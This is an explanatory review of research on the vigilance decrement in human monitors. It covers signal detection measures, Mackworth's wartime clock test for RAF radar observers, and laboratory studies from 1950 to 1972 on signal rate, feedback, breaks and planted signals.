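# The decline of human attention in monitoring tasks: evidence from radar watches, factory inspection and sea rescue

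## Monitoring tasks and how detection is measured

In a monitoring task, a person spends a long period watching or listening for something that seldom occurs. Radar operators, factory inspectors, security guards and nurses who monitor patients' vital signs all do this kind of work. As a watch goes on, they tend to miss more of what they are monitoring for, or take longer to respond to it. Psychologists call alert watching vigilance, and they call this decline the vigilance decrement.

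The decline tends to come early. In many of the studies reviewed in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter about the crews of armoured vehicles, it was complete 20 to 35 minutes after the watch began, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes. The decline is typical of monitoring tasks but not universal, according to *Vigilance* (2011), an entry in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia on health at work.

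To find out whether someone's detection has declined, a researcher first has to measure detection, and counting what the person found is not enough.

### Signals and events

A radar operator on an anti-submarine patrol watches a screen for hours. Most of the echoes on it come from waves, weather and harmless ships, and a small echo from a submarine appears rarely or never. A factory inspector stands at a belt and removes faulty parts, but nearly all the parts are sound. An aircrew member on a rescue flight searches the sea for a life raft that may not be in the area.

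A signal is what the watcher should report, such as a radar echo, a faulty part or a raft. An event is anything the watcher has to judge, whether or not it turns out to be a signal. Events are easy to count on a factory belt because every part is one, but at sea it is unclear whether to count each whitecap, each glint or each sweep of the eyes across the window. The ILO Encyclopaedia warns of the same problem for people who watch a set of constantly moving dials. Some of the measures below require a count of the events that were not signals, so for a search flight someone has to decide what counts as an event.

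The three jobs also differ in how much the watcher knows beforehand. A factory inspector knows where the next part will appear and roughly when, while a searcher at an aircraft window knows neither the place nor the time that a target will appear. According to the National Academies, both kinds of uncertainty make detection worse.

The event rate is the number of events per minute, including both signals and non-signals, and prevalence is the share of events that are signals. Suppose 30 parts a minute go past an inspector and one in 50 is faulty. The event rate is 30, the prevalence is 2%, and 36 faulty parts go past in an hour. If the factory doubles the speed of the belt while the number of faulty parts per hour stays at 36, the event rate doubles and the prevalence drops to 1%. If the inspector then does worse, the cause might be the faster pace or the lower prevalence, and a study that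 changes both at once cannot separate the two effects. Prevalence is well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A signal that the person reports is a hit, and a signal that they don't report is a miss. Reporting a non-signal is a false alarm, and not reporting one is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of signals that the person reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-signals that they report. Since every signal ends as either a hit or a miss, and every non-signal as either a false alarm or a correct rejection, these two rates also give the shares of misses and correct rejections.

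The hit rate and the false alarm rate have different denominators, so when signals are rare, false alarms can outnumber hits even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose an inspector judges 100 faulty parts and 5,000 sound ones, and rejects 85 of the faulty parts and 100 of the sound ones. The hit rate is 85% and the false alarm rate is only 2%, but more than half of the rejected parts are sound.

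A hit rate alone can mislead. The ILO Encyclopaedia points out that an observer can reach 100% by reporting every event as a signal, but the false alarm rate is then also 100%. The percentage of correct judgements can mislead too, because an inspector who passes every part judges 98% of those 5,100 parts correctly.

### A decline, and things that resemble one

The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection over time on task, meaning the time since the watch began or since the last break. It differs from detection that is poor from the first minute. A person who finds 60% of the signals in every quarter of an hour has no decrement, while a person who goes from 95% to 85% has one but still finds far more signals. The two problems often occur together, because people also detect fewer signals overall in monitoring tasks than when they judge the same signals in short sessions, ready for each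 one. But the problems need different remedies. A rest break may help a person whose detection has fallen, but not one who misses faults because they are too faint to see under the inspection lamp.

An average hit rate for the whole shift doesn't show whether detection declined. A rate of 79% could mean 79% throughout, or 85% in the first half and 73% in the second. To measure a decrement, a study has to divide the watch into periods and compare their hit rates.

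People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, however long they have been on task. This effect is separate from the decline over time and has its own literature in airport and breast screening. When a session includes both a common and a rare type of target, people still tend to miss the rare type more often. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* notes that the searcher's general level of vigilance therefore cannot be the full explanation.

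Sleepiness is harder to separate from the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) does so by distinguishing arousal, the body's general level of wakefulness, which prepares a person for anything, from vigilance, which is attention to one particular thing over a long period. On this account, the decrement is a failure to keep attention on that thing, so a well-rested person can show a decrement, and a very tired one can do badly from the start. Still, loss of sleep generally lowers detection in monitoring tasks, and in some studies it has also made the decline steeper.

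Complacency means checking an automatic system less than its actual reliability warrants. It concerns how a person divides attention between the machine and everything else, and it can occur in the first minute of a shift.

### Signal detection theory

Inspectors may score fewer hits because they have become worse at telling faulty parts from sound ones, or because they see as well as before but have become reluctant to reject a part unless they are sure. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the other. Signal detection theory, which statisticians and perception researchers developed in the early 1950s, is a method for separating the two.

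Signal detection theory starts from the idea that perception is noisy. Each part on the belt gives the inspector an impression of faultiness, which is stronger on average for faulty parts. But the light varies, the eye lands a little to one side, and the nervous system itself fluctuates, so a sound part sometimes looks worse than a faulty one. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, stresses that the resulting errors are not guesses, because an inspector who rejects a sound part really did have the impression of a fault.

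A plot of how often each strength of impression occurs shows two overlapping bell-shaped curves, one for sound parts and another, further to the right, for faulty parts. The inspector sets a criterion somewhere along the scale and rejects any part whose impression is stronger. The hit rate is the share of the faulty-part curve that lies beyond the criterion, and the false alarm rate is the share of the sound-part curve that lies beyond it. Moving the criterion to the right lowers both rates. The hit rate can rise while the false alarm rate falls only if the curves overlap less.

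Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely a bell curve spreads). The criterion measure, c, is the distance from the point midway between the peaks to the place where the observer draws the line. A c of zero means no leaning either way, and a positive c means caution. Both follow from the two rates:

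d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve, with its peak at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the peak, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the peak, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(2%) is about −2.05.

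The formulas for d′ and c follow from the positions of the two curves and the criterion. Measured from the peak of the sound-part curve, the faulty-part curve peaks at d′ and the criterion is at k. A false alarm rate of 2% means that 2% of the sound-part curve lies above k, so k is 2.05. In general, k equals −z(false alarm rate). By the same reasoning, the faulty-part peak is z(hit rate) above k, so d′ equals k plus z(hit rate). The midpoint between the peaks is at d′/2, and c equals k minus d′/2.

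Even when eyesight does not change, the criterion tends to rise when false alarms have serious consequences and when signals are rare, and to fall when a miss would be disastrous. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out two assumptions needed for d′ to stay constant as the criterion shifts. Both curves must be normal (bell-shaped), and both must have the same spread. If either assumption fails, d′ will shift with the criterion even though the overlap has not changed. Observers have to rate their confidence to reveal such a failure, because yes-or-no reports alone cannot.

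### A worked example

Suppose a factory totals an inspector's results over many shifts, separately for the first and last half hour of each shift, and each total covers 100 faulty parts and 5,000 sound ones. In the first half hour, the inspector catches 85 of the faulty parts and wrongly rejects 100 sound ones. In the last half hour, the inspector catches only 73 faulty parts. Explaining this drop also requires the number of false alarms, meaning sound parts wrongly rejected, in the last half hour.

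| Period and explanation | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half hour | 85% | 2% | 3.09 | 0.51 |
| Last half hour, more cautious | 73% | 0.66% | 3.09 | 0.93 |
| Last half hour, less sensitive | 73% | 2% | 2.67 | 0.72 |

For the first half hour, z(85%) is 1.04 and z(2%) is −2.05, so d′ is 3.09 and c is half of 1.02, or 0.51. If wrongly rejected parts fall from 100 to 33, a rate of 0.66%, d′ is unchanged and c rises to 0.93. The inspector can still tell good parts from bad equally well and has only become more cautious about rejecting parts. If wrongly rejected parts stay at 100, d′ drops to 2.67, and the inspector has lost some ability to tell good parts from bad.

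In that last case c also rises, from 0.51 to 0.72, although the inspector is no more cautious. The inspector still calls a part faulty only when the impression is at least 2.05 standard deviations above the average for sound parts. But c is the distance between that threshold and the midpoint of the two curves, and the midpoint has shifted because the faulty-part curve has moved closer to the sound-part curve. A rise in c is therefore poor evidence of caution unless the false alarm rate has also fallen.

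### When false alarms are close to zero

The example works because 100 false alarms are easy to distinguish from 33. Many monitoring tasks produce far fewer. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) call this a floor effect in *Beyond detection rate*. A false-alarm rate that starts at or near zero has no room to fall, so it can't show whether observers have become more cautious or less sensitive.

When false alarms are rare, a single watch cannot show whether an observer has lost sensitivity or become more cautious. Suppose an observer judges 1,000 non-signals in each half hour and starts with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, or one false alarm on average. Hits again fall from 85% to 73%. If the cause is lost sensitivity, the expected number of false alarms stays at one. If the cause is caution, the rate has to drop to about 0.02%, which gives an expected number of 0.2. By chance alone, a half hour with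 no false alarms would occur more than a third of the time in the first case and about four-fifths of the time in the second.

The formulas add another problem, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. Stanislaw and Todorov list several solutions, the most common of which is to replace a count of zero with half a false alarm. If the observer makes no false alarms in either half hour, both periods get the same artificial rate of 0.05%, and d′ is 4.33 for the first and 3.90 for the second. This apparent loss of sensitivity comes entirely from the fall in hits, and the calculation would give the same result if the observer had only grown more cautious.

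A third way to lose hits is through lapses, in which the observer looks away, dozes off or lets their mind wander, and reports neither signals nor non-signals. If the inspector in the worked example lapses for a seventh of the last half hour and otherwise performs as before, hits fall to 73% and wrongly rejected parts fall from 100 to about 86. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.73 and a c of 0.75, which are close to the figures for lost sensitivity, and it would take a great many shifts to tell 86 false alarms from 100. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) also write that a stretch without responses is difficult to distinguish from a mixture of more caution and less sensitivity. Researchers have disagreed since the early 1960s about which of the three accounts for the decline, and in which tasks.

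## Wartime radar watches and Mackworth's clock test, 1943 to 1950

Systematic research on the vigilance decrement began because British radar observers missed more submarines the longer they kept watch. Their aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay, which German submarines crossed on their way to the Atlantic. On these long flights, an observer often had to watch the screen continuously for a submarine's small blip. The National Academies point out that the observers had extensive training and an obvious motive to do well, so poor training or low motivation is unlikely to explain the misses.

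The Royal Air Force asked for help, and in 1943 the work went to the psychologist Norman Mackworth. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, he first examined the operators' working conditions and then reproduced their main features in a laboratory. He belonged to a group that the Medical Research Council, Britain's public funder of medical research, maintained at the Cambridge Psychological Laboratory. The MRC Applied Psychology Unit's *Progress Report* (1946) describes how the whole group turned to war work, on subjects from pilot selection to stimulant drugs. In early 1944 the Council made the group a separate unit under Kenneth Craik, who died in an accident a year later.

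### Watch rules before the published results

The first reports went to the armed services. In 1943 Craik and Mackworth wrote *Preliminary notes on the optimum length of ASV Mark III watch* for Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that hunted submarines. The ASV Mark III was one of several models of "air to surface vessel" radar. In the same year R. W. Ditchburn reported to the Admiralty on what makes look-outs more or less efficient. In 1944 I. H. Anderson wrote a report for the American Office of Scientific Research and Development on fatigue in radar operators and how their efficiency depends on the length and repetition of operating periods. Repetition matters on a long patrol because the same few people return to the screen several times.

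Mackworth wrote up his main laboratory test for the services in 1944 but did not publish it until 1948, in the paper *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. A longer account followed in his *Researches on the measurement of human performance* (1950), a 156-page government report.

In its Anti-Submarine Tactical Instruction No. 41, Coastal Command told crews to keep a continuous radar watch, day and night, on the Mark III and three later models. Each operator was to watch the screen for no more than 45 minutes "when possible". A relief then took over, and the first operator spent at least an hour on some other duty before returning. At least two visual look-outs had to be on watch at any time, and the captain was to change them every half hour if the crew allowed it.

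Two radar operators could not have kept to this rule, because each would have had only 45 minutes away from the screen while the other watched. Three operators would each have had 90 minutes. The rule applied only "when possible", which may have depended largely on how many trained operators an aircraft carried. The hour away from the screen was not necessarily a rest, since the "other duty" could have been a turn as a look-out.

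The instruction gives eye fatigue as the reason for changing operators. Mackworth's experiments later gave grounds to doubt that tired eyes were the main problem.

### The clock test

The clock test reduces a radar watch to one judgement, repeated thousands of times. The observer sat alone and watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white face like the second hand of a clock. The pointer jumped forward by a fixed distance once a second. At rare and irregular intervals it jumped twice that distance, and the observer had to press a key to report it. Each jump was an event, and each double jump was a signal. The main version lasted two hours, so at an event rate of 60 a minute an observer judged about 7,200 events in a session. An observer who missed a double jump had no other chance to see it, because the pointer moved on a second later.

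Accounts of the test conflict on how often the signals came. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (2022), gives 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour. Over two hours, the first rate produces 72 signals, or 1% of jumps, and the second produces 48, or about 0.67%. Broadbent mentions in *Perception and Communication* (1958) that some intervals between signals were much longer than others, so the two figures could both be right if each half hour held 12 signals within 20 minutes, followed by a long gap. This is a guess, and it doesn't resolve the conflict.

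Detection was best in the first half hour. According to the National Academies' summary, it was about 10 percent lower in the second and fell slightly further in the third and fourth. Broadbent also describes the first half hour as considerably better than any other. Shalev writes that performance fell "drastically", which is a strong word for a loss of this size. If each observer had 12 signals per half hour, a fall of ten percentage points would mean about one extra miss in that time. That difference is too small to detect reliably in one person's record, so the finding depends on group averages.

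The division into half hours also makes it hard to tell when detection began to fall. The half-hour totals would look much the same if the decline had started after ten minutes, so the clock test doesn't establish that attention fails after 30 minutes, though people often cite it as evidence for this. Later studies in the National Academies' review found that much of the loss comes before 30 minutes.

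The average also hides large differences between people. According to Broadbent, observers who made few mistakes at the start showed little decline, while those who made many did even worse after the first half hour. Choosing operators by their score in a short test would therefore select people who made fewer mistakes at the start and also declined less, at least on this task.

### What kept detection up

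Mackworth then varied the conditions to find out what would prevent the decline. In the simplest variation, two people took half-hour turns at the clock. Detection then stayed roughly constant, so a half-hour break was enough for a full recovery. The decline on the clock test therefore wears off quickly, unlike the exhaustion that builds up over a ten-hour flight or a week of short nights. Researchers had already studied rest pauses for factory inspectors, and Mackworth cited a 1932 report on inspection work.

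In another version the observer stayed at the clock for the full two hours, but after the first hour the experimenter telephoned and asked for an even better effort. Accounts of the effect also conflict. Broadbent says that efficiency returned to its full level but that the improvement faded after another half hour. Shalev also reports a sharp rise, but adds that waiting for the call made performance worse overall. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate list the telephone call among the interruptions that could reduce or eliminate the decline, but do not mention that the benefit was temporary.

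All three accounts agree that the call helped, but their disagreement affects how to explain the improvement. If Shalev is right, the observers divided their attention between the clock and the telephone during the first hour, and they may have improved afterwards partly because they no longer had to wait for the call. If waiting did not impair their performance, the message itself must have caused the improvement.

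A warning of danger did not improve detection in one version of Mackworth's clock test, which added a second display where a pointer representing an aircraft travelled over a map. The observers were told beforehand to be especially alert when the aircraft entered a certain zone, where they should also expect more signals. The aircraft entered the zone after an hour, but the observers' detection declined just as it did in people who had no such instructions.

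The telephone call and the danger zone were both introduced after an hour, and observers were asked for extra effort in both cases, but only the call helped. Encouragement alone therefore cannot explain the call's effect. One difference is that observers would hear the call even if they weren't paying attention, but had to look at the map and remember what the zone meant. Another is that the call interrupted an otherwise uneventful session. The experiment does not separate these possibilities. Shalev concludes from the result that making people more aware of a task's aims does not relieve the decline, but Mackworth tried only one way of doing so, and it gave the observers a second thing to watch.

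Feedback had a more lasting effect than the telephone call. Shortly after every signal, a loudspeaker message told the observer whether they had caught or missed it. With this feedback, detection stayed level for the whole two hours. The messages told observers how well they were doing, but also broke the silence at least two dozen times an hour and revealed how often signals came. Any of these effects might have kept detection up. The method could not be used in a patrol aircraft, because nobody on board could tell the operator that they had just missed a submarine.

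Benzedrine, a brand of amphetamine, also kept detection at its starting level throughout the watch. Dummy tablets had no effect, so the benefit did not come from observers believing they had taken a stimulant. Mackworth and D. Russell Davis tested benzedrine and related drugs for all three armed services, and the MRC Applied Psychology Unit reports that the experiments led to accepted rules for giving these drugs. Noyes, in a short history of research on vigilance and the supervision of machines, lists amphetamine among Mackworth's remedies but says it helped only in the short term.

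Mackworth found that an unaided person in a silent room usually did not maintain performance on the clock test for two hours without a break. People who had feedback or benzedrine did, so Shalev's conclusion from this work that maintaining performance over long periods is beyond human capacity is too general.

### The radar and listening versions

The clock test was very different from watching a radar screen, and Mackworth checked whether the decline would appear in other tasks. One was a simulated radar display. Each echo stayed visible for four seconds and could appear in any of several places. An observer looking at one part of the screen might miss an echo in another, even though it lasted much longer than a double jump of the clock. Detection of dim echoes fell sharply over the watch, as detection had in the clock test, but there was little decline for bright echoes.

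This result suggests that designers can partly make up for long watches by making the signals on a display clearer. It is also harder to blame the decline on boredom alone, because a screen with rare bright echoes is presumably about as boring as one with rare dim echoes, yet observers' performance held up much better with the bright ones.

In the listening version, observers heard regular bursts of tone and had to report the rare bursts that lasted longer than the rest. Detection declined here too, and feedback prevented the decline, as it had on the clock. Observers did not need their eyes for this task, so neither tired eyes nor glancing away can have caused the decline. Tired eyes may well have made a radar watch harder, but they are unlikely to be the whole cause of the decline in the other versions.

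### Mackworth's explanation: inhibition

Mackworth took his explanation from research on animal learning. In experiments like Ivan Pavlov's, a dog learns to salivate at a flash of light because food follows the flash. If the flashes continue without food, the dog salivates less and less, which learning theorists call extinction. Pavlov thought that the dog still remembers the response, but that an opposing process, inhibition, builds up in its nervous system and holds the response back.

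Similarly, an observer at the clock learns to press a key when the pointer makes a double jump, then spends two hours alone with no reward for pressing it. Mackworth proposed that inhibition builds up during the watch and suppresses the response.

Several of the variations fit this idea. Feedback resembles the food, since each message rewards a correct response and so prevents extinction. The telephone call resembles an unexpected sound that briefly restores a response the dog had stopped making, an effect Pavlov called disinhibition. An extinguished response also tends to return by itself after a rest, as detection did in the observers who worked alternate half hours.

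The idea of inhibition also fits Mackworth's definition of vigilance. Hemmerich and colleagues trace the word to the neurologist Henry Head, who used it for the body's readiness to react as it recovers from injury. Mackworth turned this into a "psychological readiness to perceive and respond", and held that people need not be conscious of it. Inhibition could therefore lower this readiness without the observer noticing.

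Broadbent accepts that the decline on the clock test resembles extinction, but discusses a serious difficulty with explaining it that way. If unrewarded responses to the signal cause the decline, detection should fall faster when signals are frequent, because the observer makes more unrewarded responses. Some later experiments found the opposite. A defender of the theory can reply that the ordinary jumps cause the decline. On this account, the observer stops responding to thousands of ordinary jumps, and the inhibition spreads to the double jump because it looks so much like them. This answers the objection, but it changes the theory, which now attributes the decline to events that call for no response rather than to responses that go unrewarded.

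Bright echoes are also a problem for the inhibition theory. Reports of them went unrewarded, just as reports of dim echoes did, so inhibition should have built up in both cases. Bright echoes may be strong enough to overcome the inhibition while dim ones are not, but testing this explanation would require a measure of inhibition separate from the misses it is supposed to explain, and Mackworth's tests did not provide one.

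Broadbent also objects that inhibition theory assumes two opposing states in the nervous system, one that favours a response and one that holds it back, when changes in a single state of readiness might be enough. Performance in monitoring tasks sometimes improves or oscillates, and there was some evidence that observers needed to warm up at the start of the clock test. A process that only builds up during the watch does not explain this. Calling the decline extinction also does not settle its cause, because psychologists disagreed about what causes extinction in dogs. Klein and Feltmate quote a complaint from an early review that theories of this period were too loosely worded to test properly. Mackworth's measure, the share of signals missed, could not show whether observers had become less sensitive or more cautious, a question researchers began to dispute in 1961.

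### From the clock to the aircraft

The clock test left out much of a radar operator's work. The pointer was always in the same place and jumped on the second, so the observer knew exactly where and when to look. A radar operator had to search a screen on which waves and harmless ships also produced echoes. The operator's one advantage was time. Instruction No. 41 sets out what crews should do when a blip fades and the operator is "reasonably sure" that it came from a submarine, so at least some echoes lasted long enough to study.

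Signals were also unrealistically frequent. An observer at the clock had dozens of chances to press the key in two hours, while a radar operator could fly a whole patrol without a submarine in range. Mackworth could hardly have made signals that rare, since a test with one signal per session would have needed an enormous number of observers. The laboratory also had no engine noise, no crew to talk to and no enemy. The overall effect of these differences isn't obvious, because danger and company might keep an operator alert, while noise and hours of flying might make him less alert.

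The best evidence that the decline also occurred in the air comes from the RAF's own records. Broadbent reports that after Mackworth's results reached the RAF, past submarine detections were sorted by how long the operator had been on watch, and they showed a similar rapid drop. This evidence is valuable because it comes from trained crews on real patrols. But the records include only the submarines that operators found, so they don't show what proportion was detected. If many watches ended after about half an hour, fewer operators were at their screens in the later periods, and detections would have fallen for that reason alone. Correcting for this would require dividing the detections in each period by the hours of watching in that period, and Broadbent does not say whether anyone did.

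The evidence that the research shortened radar watches is circumstantial. Craik and Mackworth advised Coastal Command on watches with the Mark III radar, and Instruction No. 41 limits watches to 45 minutes on the Mark III and later models but sets no limit for the older Mark II. This close match suggests a link, but the published transcript of the instruction is undated and mentions no research. A limit taken straight from the clock test would probably have been 30 minutes, the length of turn Coastal Command gave visual look-outs.

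Coastal Command's scientists may have recommended the limit independently, or an experienced captain may have done so. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) records that the Command had its own section of scientists from June 1941, and that they worked on sighting problems and on the use of airborne radar.

Noyes writes that radar operators had been on eight-hour shifts before the 45-minute limit, but the two figures may measure different things. An operator could be on duty for eight hours and spend only 45 minutes at a time at the screen, so the limit may have been a less drastic change than it looks. To show that watches became shorter, a historian would need to know how long operators sat at the screen before the rule and whether crews followed it afterwards.

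In its 1946 report, the Cambridge unit credits Mackworth with immediate practical effects on the design of RAF control rooms, and it mentions the rules for stimulant drugs. It does not claim that he had a similar effect on radar watches. Most of the unit's detailed wartime results were still in unpublished reports, so the omission is only weak evidence that he did not influence them.

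## Laboratory studies of what speeds or slows the decline, 1950 to 1972

Norman Mackworth's clock test showed a decline on one display under one set of conditions. Psychologists spent the next two decades varying the display, signals and working conditions to find out what makes the decline steeper, smaller or absent. The American armed forces paid for much of this work. The observers included soldiers, students and housewives. Many of the results conflict, partly because changing one feature of a monitoring task often changes another.

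### How often signals come

Observers tend to detect a larger share of signals when signals come more often. H. M. Jenkins reported this in 1958 for people watching a visual display, and several other experimenters found the same in the 1950s and 1960s. The decline in detection was also usually smaller when signals were more frequent.

The effect of signal rate depends on the task. Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, report 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees in Texas. Each man sat in a soundproof booth and watched a ring of 20 red lamps that lit one after another, four a second. The signal to detect was a lamp that failed to light. The experimenters compared rates of 24 and six signals an hour. The higher rate reliably improved detection in only one experiment, in which 80 men worked at both rates, half of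 them with the lamps and half with a dial. It helped with the lamps but not with the dial, on which the men detected 95% of the signals anyway.

Observers' expectations of how often signals will appear matter as well as the actual rate. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, describes experiments in which Colquhoun and Baddeley gave observers a practice session with a signal prevalence of 18% or 2%, then a longer test at one of these levels. Observers who had practised at 18% detected more signals in the test. The decline was steepest among those for whom the prevalence changed between practice and test. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, notes that experimenters generally gave a short practice with signals at a much higher rate than in the test. Part of the decline they recorded may therefore have come from observers learning how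 rare signals were in the test.

### Holland's key

In *Human Vigilance* (1958), James Holland proposed that detecting a signal rewards the observer for looking. His observers sat in the dark in front of a dial and had to report when its pointer moved. They could see the dial only by pressing a key, which lit it for a fraction of a second, so Holland could count how often they looked.

He then scheduled signals the way animal psychologists schedule food. When a signal came a fixed time after the last detection, observers pressed slowly at first and faster as the next signal approached. When it came after a fixed number of presses, they pressed quickly. Animals working for food respond in similar patterns.

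Holland's idea also fits the finding that frequent signals help, which Mackworth's theory of inhibition had trouble explaining. If detecting a signal is itself the reward, frequent signals should keep people looking.

An ordinary display needs no key, however, and people may not ration their glances as they ration key presses. Schroeder and a colleague partly addressed this objection by making signals depend on eye movements instead, and found that the schedule of detections controlled those too. The result doesn't show how many misses come from not looking, since a person can look straight at a pointer and fail to notice that it has moved.

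### Event rate

In 1964 Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett showed observers a bar of light that moved twice in each event. The second movement was normally 29 mm, but in a signal it was 35 mm. Each 80-minute session contained 15 signals. Observers detected about 90% of them at five events a minute and about 30% at 30 events a minute, and detection declined over the session only at the faster rate. (Reece gives the faster rate as 15 a minute, but her figure for prevalence implies 30.) In Holland's terms, observers had to judge about 27 events for each possible detection at the slower rate and 160 at the faster rate.

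As Reece points out, the faster rate also cut prevalence, from 3.7% to 0.6%. In 1968, Loeb and Binford separated rate from prevalence more carefully, using 6, 12 and 24 events a minute, and still found fewer detections at faster rates, for both lights and sounds. However, they did not test any single prevalence at all three rates. The National Academies cite two further experiments in which faster rates still reduced detections when prevalence was equal.

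The evidence that a fast event rate lowers detection is therefore good, despite one contrary result from 1969. A fast rate may also steepen the decline, but this is less certain. Taub and Osborne found in 1968 that a fast rate lowered detection without changing how quickly detection fell, while the National Academies conclude that the decline tends to be more pronounced at fast rates.

### How strong and how long the signal is

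Stronger signals are easier to detect throughout a watch, but experimenters disagreed about whether they also prevent the decline. Reece's experiment had the advantage of adjusting the signal to each person. She measured how well 30 people could tell two visual stimuli apart, then set the difference so that they judged correctly 90%, 75% or 60% of the time in a short test. During the watch, the 90% group showed no decline, the 75% group showed a sharp one, and the 60% group showed a smaller one, perhaps because their performance started so low that it had less room to fall. In 1972, however, Guralnick had found a decline even among people who could detect 99% of his signals in a pilot test, and it was only slightly smaller than the decline in a harder version of the task.

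Very brief signals produced some of the largest declines in detection. In Jane Mackworth's *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task*, housewives watched a continuously moving clock hand and had to report when it paused for a quarter of a second. It paused 180 times in an hour. The women detected 72% of the pauses in the first ten minutes, 63% in the second ten and 57% in the third, then stayed at roughly that level. In 1963 C. H. Baker varied the length of the pause on a similar clock. The declines were very large for the shortest pauses, but for pauses of 0.6 or 0.8 seconds, detection stayed close to the range that Teichner found typical of other displays.

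### Uncertainty about when and where

Baker reported in 1959 that detection declined when the intervals between signals varied widely but not when they were more regular. Adams (1963), in *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, doubted this, because Baker's observers had no practice at learning the intervals and sometimes missed signals, which would have distorted their idea of the timing. Adams and Boulter gave 60 people a practice session and then a three-hour watch in which the signal was a number that stayed visible for five seconds. Signals came every 220 seconds for one group, at moderately varied intervals for a second, and at intervals ranging from 15 seconds to 15 minutes for a third. Responses slowed by about the same amount in all three groups.

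In another experiment, signals appeared on three boxes so far apart that observers had to turn their heads. People who could predict both the time and the box responded fastest. Unpredictable timing slowed responses somewhat, and an unpredictable box slowed them much more. These delays were present throughout the watch, so uncertainty mostly lowered overall performance rather than making the decline steeper.

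### Sight and hearing

Detection tends to be higher and steadier for sounds than for sights, according to the National Academies. One reason is that people can look away from a screen but still hear what comes through headphones. Performance on a visual task can match performance on a listening task when observers cannot avoid seeing the signals. Reece's example is people judging the brightness of lights with their eyelids taped shut.

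Gruber (1963), in *Sensory Alternation and Performance in a Vigilance Task*, found little difference between sight and hearing after matching the signals for difficulty. Eight high-school students each kept four two-hour watches, in which they reported breaks of a tenth of a second in a faint line, a faint tone or both.

| Condition | Signals detected | False alarms, all students |
|---|---|---|
| Sight only | 70.9% | 51 |
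| Hearing only | 67.2% | 78 |
| Both at once | 81.9% | 12 |
| Alternating every 30 minutes | 84.4% | 39 |

When a signal is presented to both senses, the observer can check one against the other, which would explain why there were few false alarms. Alternating between sight and hearing offers no such check, yet detection rose during the watch. The small interruption of a light blinking every half hour cannot explain the gain, because it occurred in all four conditions. Switching senses seems to have helped, but only eight students were tested, and they differed greatly. One detected 90% of signals by sight and 45% by hearing.

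### Breaks, supervision and feedback

Rest gave the clearest benefit in the Texas experiments. Bergum and Lehr compared men who watched the lamps for 90 minutes without a break with men who left the booth for ten minutes after each half hour. At both signal rates, detection stayed high and almost constant among the men with breaks but fell among the others.

Visits from a superior also helped. A lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant entered the booth about four times in 135 minutes, stayed until at least one signal had occurred, and pointed out any that the man missed. The supervised men detected more signals throughout, although their performance also fell at first. Each visit combined rank, feedback and an interruption, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

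Men who gained 20 cents for each hit and lost 20 cents for each miss did better than unpaid men for the first 20 minutes of a one-hour watch, but no better afterwards. In the next session, when they were not paid, they did worse than men who had never been paid.

Feedback had kept detection steady on the clock test, but it was much less effective here. A green light marked each hit and a red light each miss. Men who got this feedback did slightly better than those without it, but the difference was not statistically reliable, and detection declined in every group.

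Adams and Humes trained observers in two three-hour sessions by telling them after each response how it compared with their own best average time. These observers responded faster than others and kept their advantage in two later sessions without feedback. Another group heard a neutral message after each response and gained nothing, so the information mattered and not just the sound of a voice. Although feedback made observers faster overall, their responses still slowed during every session.

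### Planted signals

Experimenters can also add artificial signals to the real ones. Reece describes a 1964 test by Wilkinson that used tones. Most lasted half a second, and observers had to report shorter ones of 0.37 seconds. Adding 40 artificial 0.37-second tones improved detection of the real signals, and feedback improved it further, but false alarms also increased. To the observers, the added tones made signals more common, and they seem to have become more willing to report one.

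Planted signals that differ from the real ones have helped less consistently. Wilkinson found that tones of 0.66 seconds helped even more, but observers who heard them also had full feedback. Bergum and Lehr planted a distinctive light or a loud tone among the lamp failures, without feedback, and detection declined as much as before. Baker and O'Hanlon added a second display with artificial signals in 1968 and found no overall gain. Merely breaking the monotony with an artificial event does not reliably keep people alert. Planted signals probably work best when people take them for real ones, and airports later used planted images this way.

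### Three clocks and 36 aircraft

Most of these tasks had one simple display, but Jerison asked observers to watch three at once. According to the National Academies, the decline then began with the first signal instead of after five or ten minutes.

Adams and his colleagues at the University of Illinois gave observers a simulated air defence task in which six aircraft symbols moved slowly across a screen for three hours. Each symbol carried the letter G, and a signal was a change from G to F that lasted 20 seconds. Observers detected at least 96% of the changes in every condition of the first experiment. Their responses became slower during the watch, but usually by less than a second. With 36 symbols, responses were slower overall, but the decline was no worse. Performance also did not deteriorate from day to day over nine consecutive daily sessions.

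Some observers also had to decide whether the changed symbol was above or below the centre line and whether its number was odd or even. Their responses did not slow significantly during the watch. Adams thought making a decision might keep the brain aroused, but other mental work did not have the same effect. In a separate task, people who had to remember the last number shown at each of four places slowed down like everyone else.

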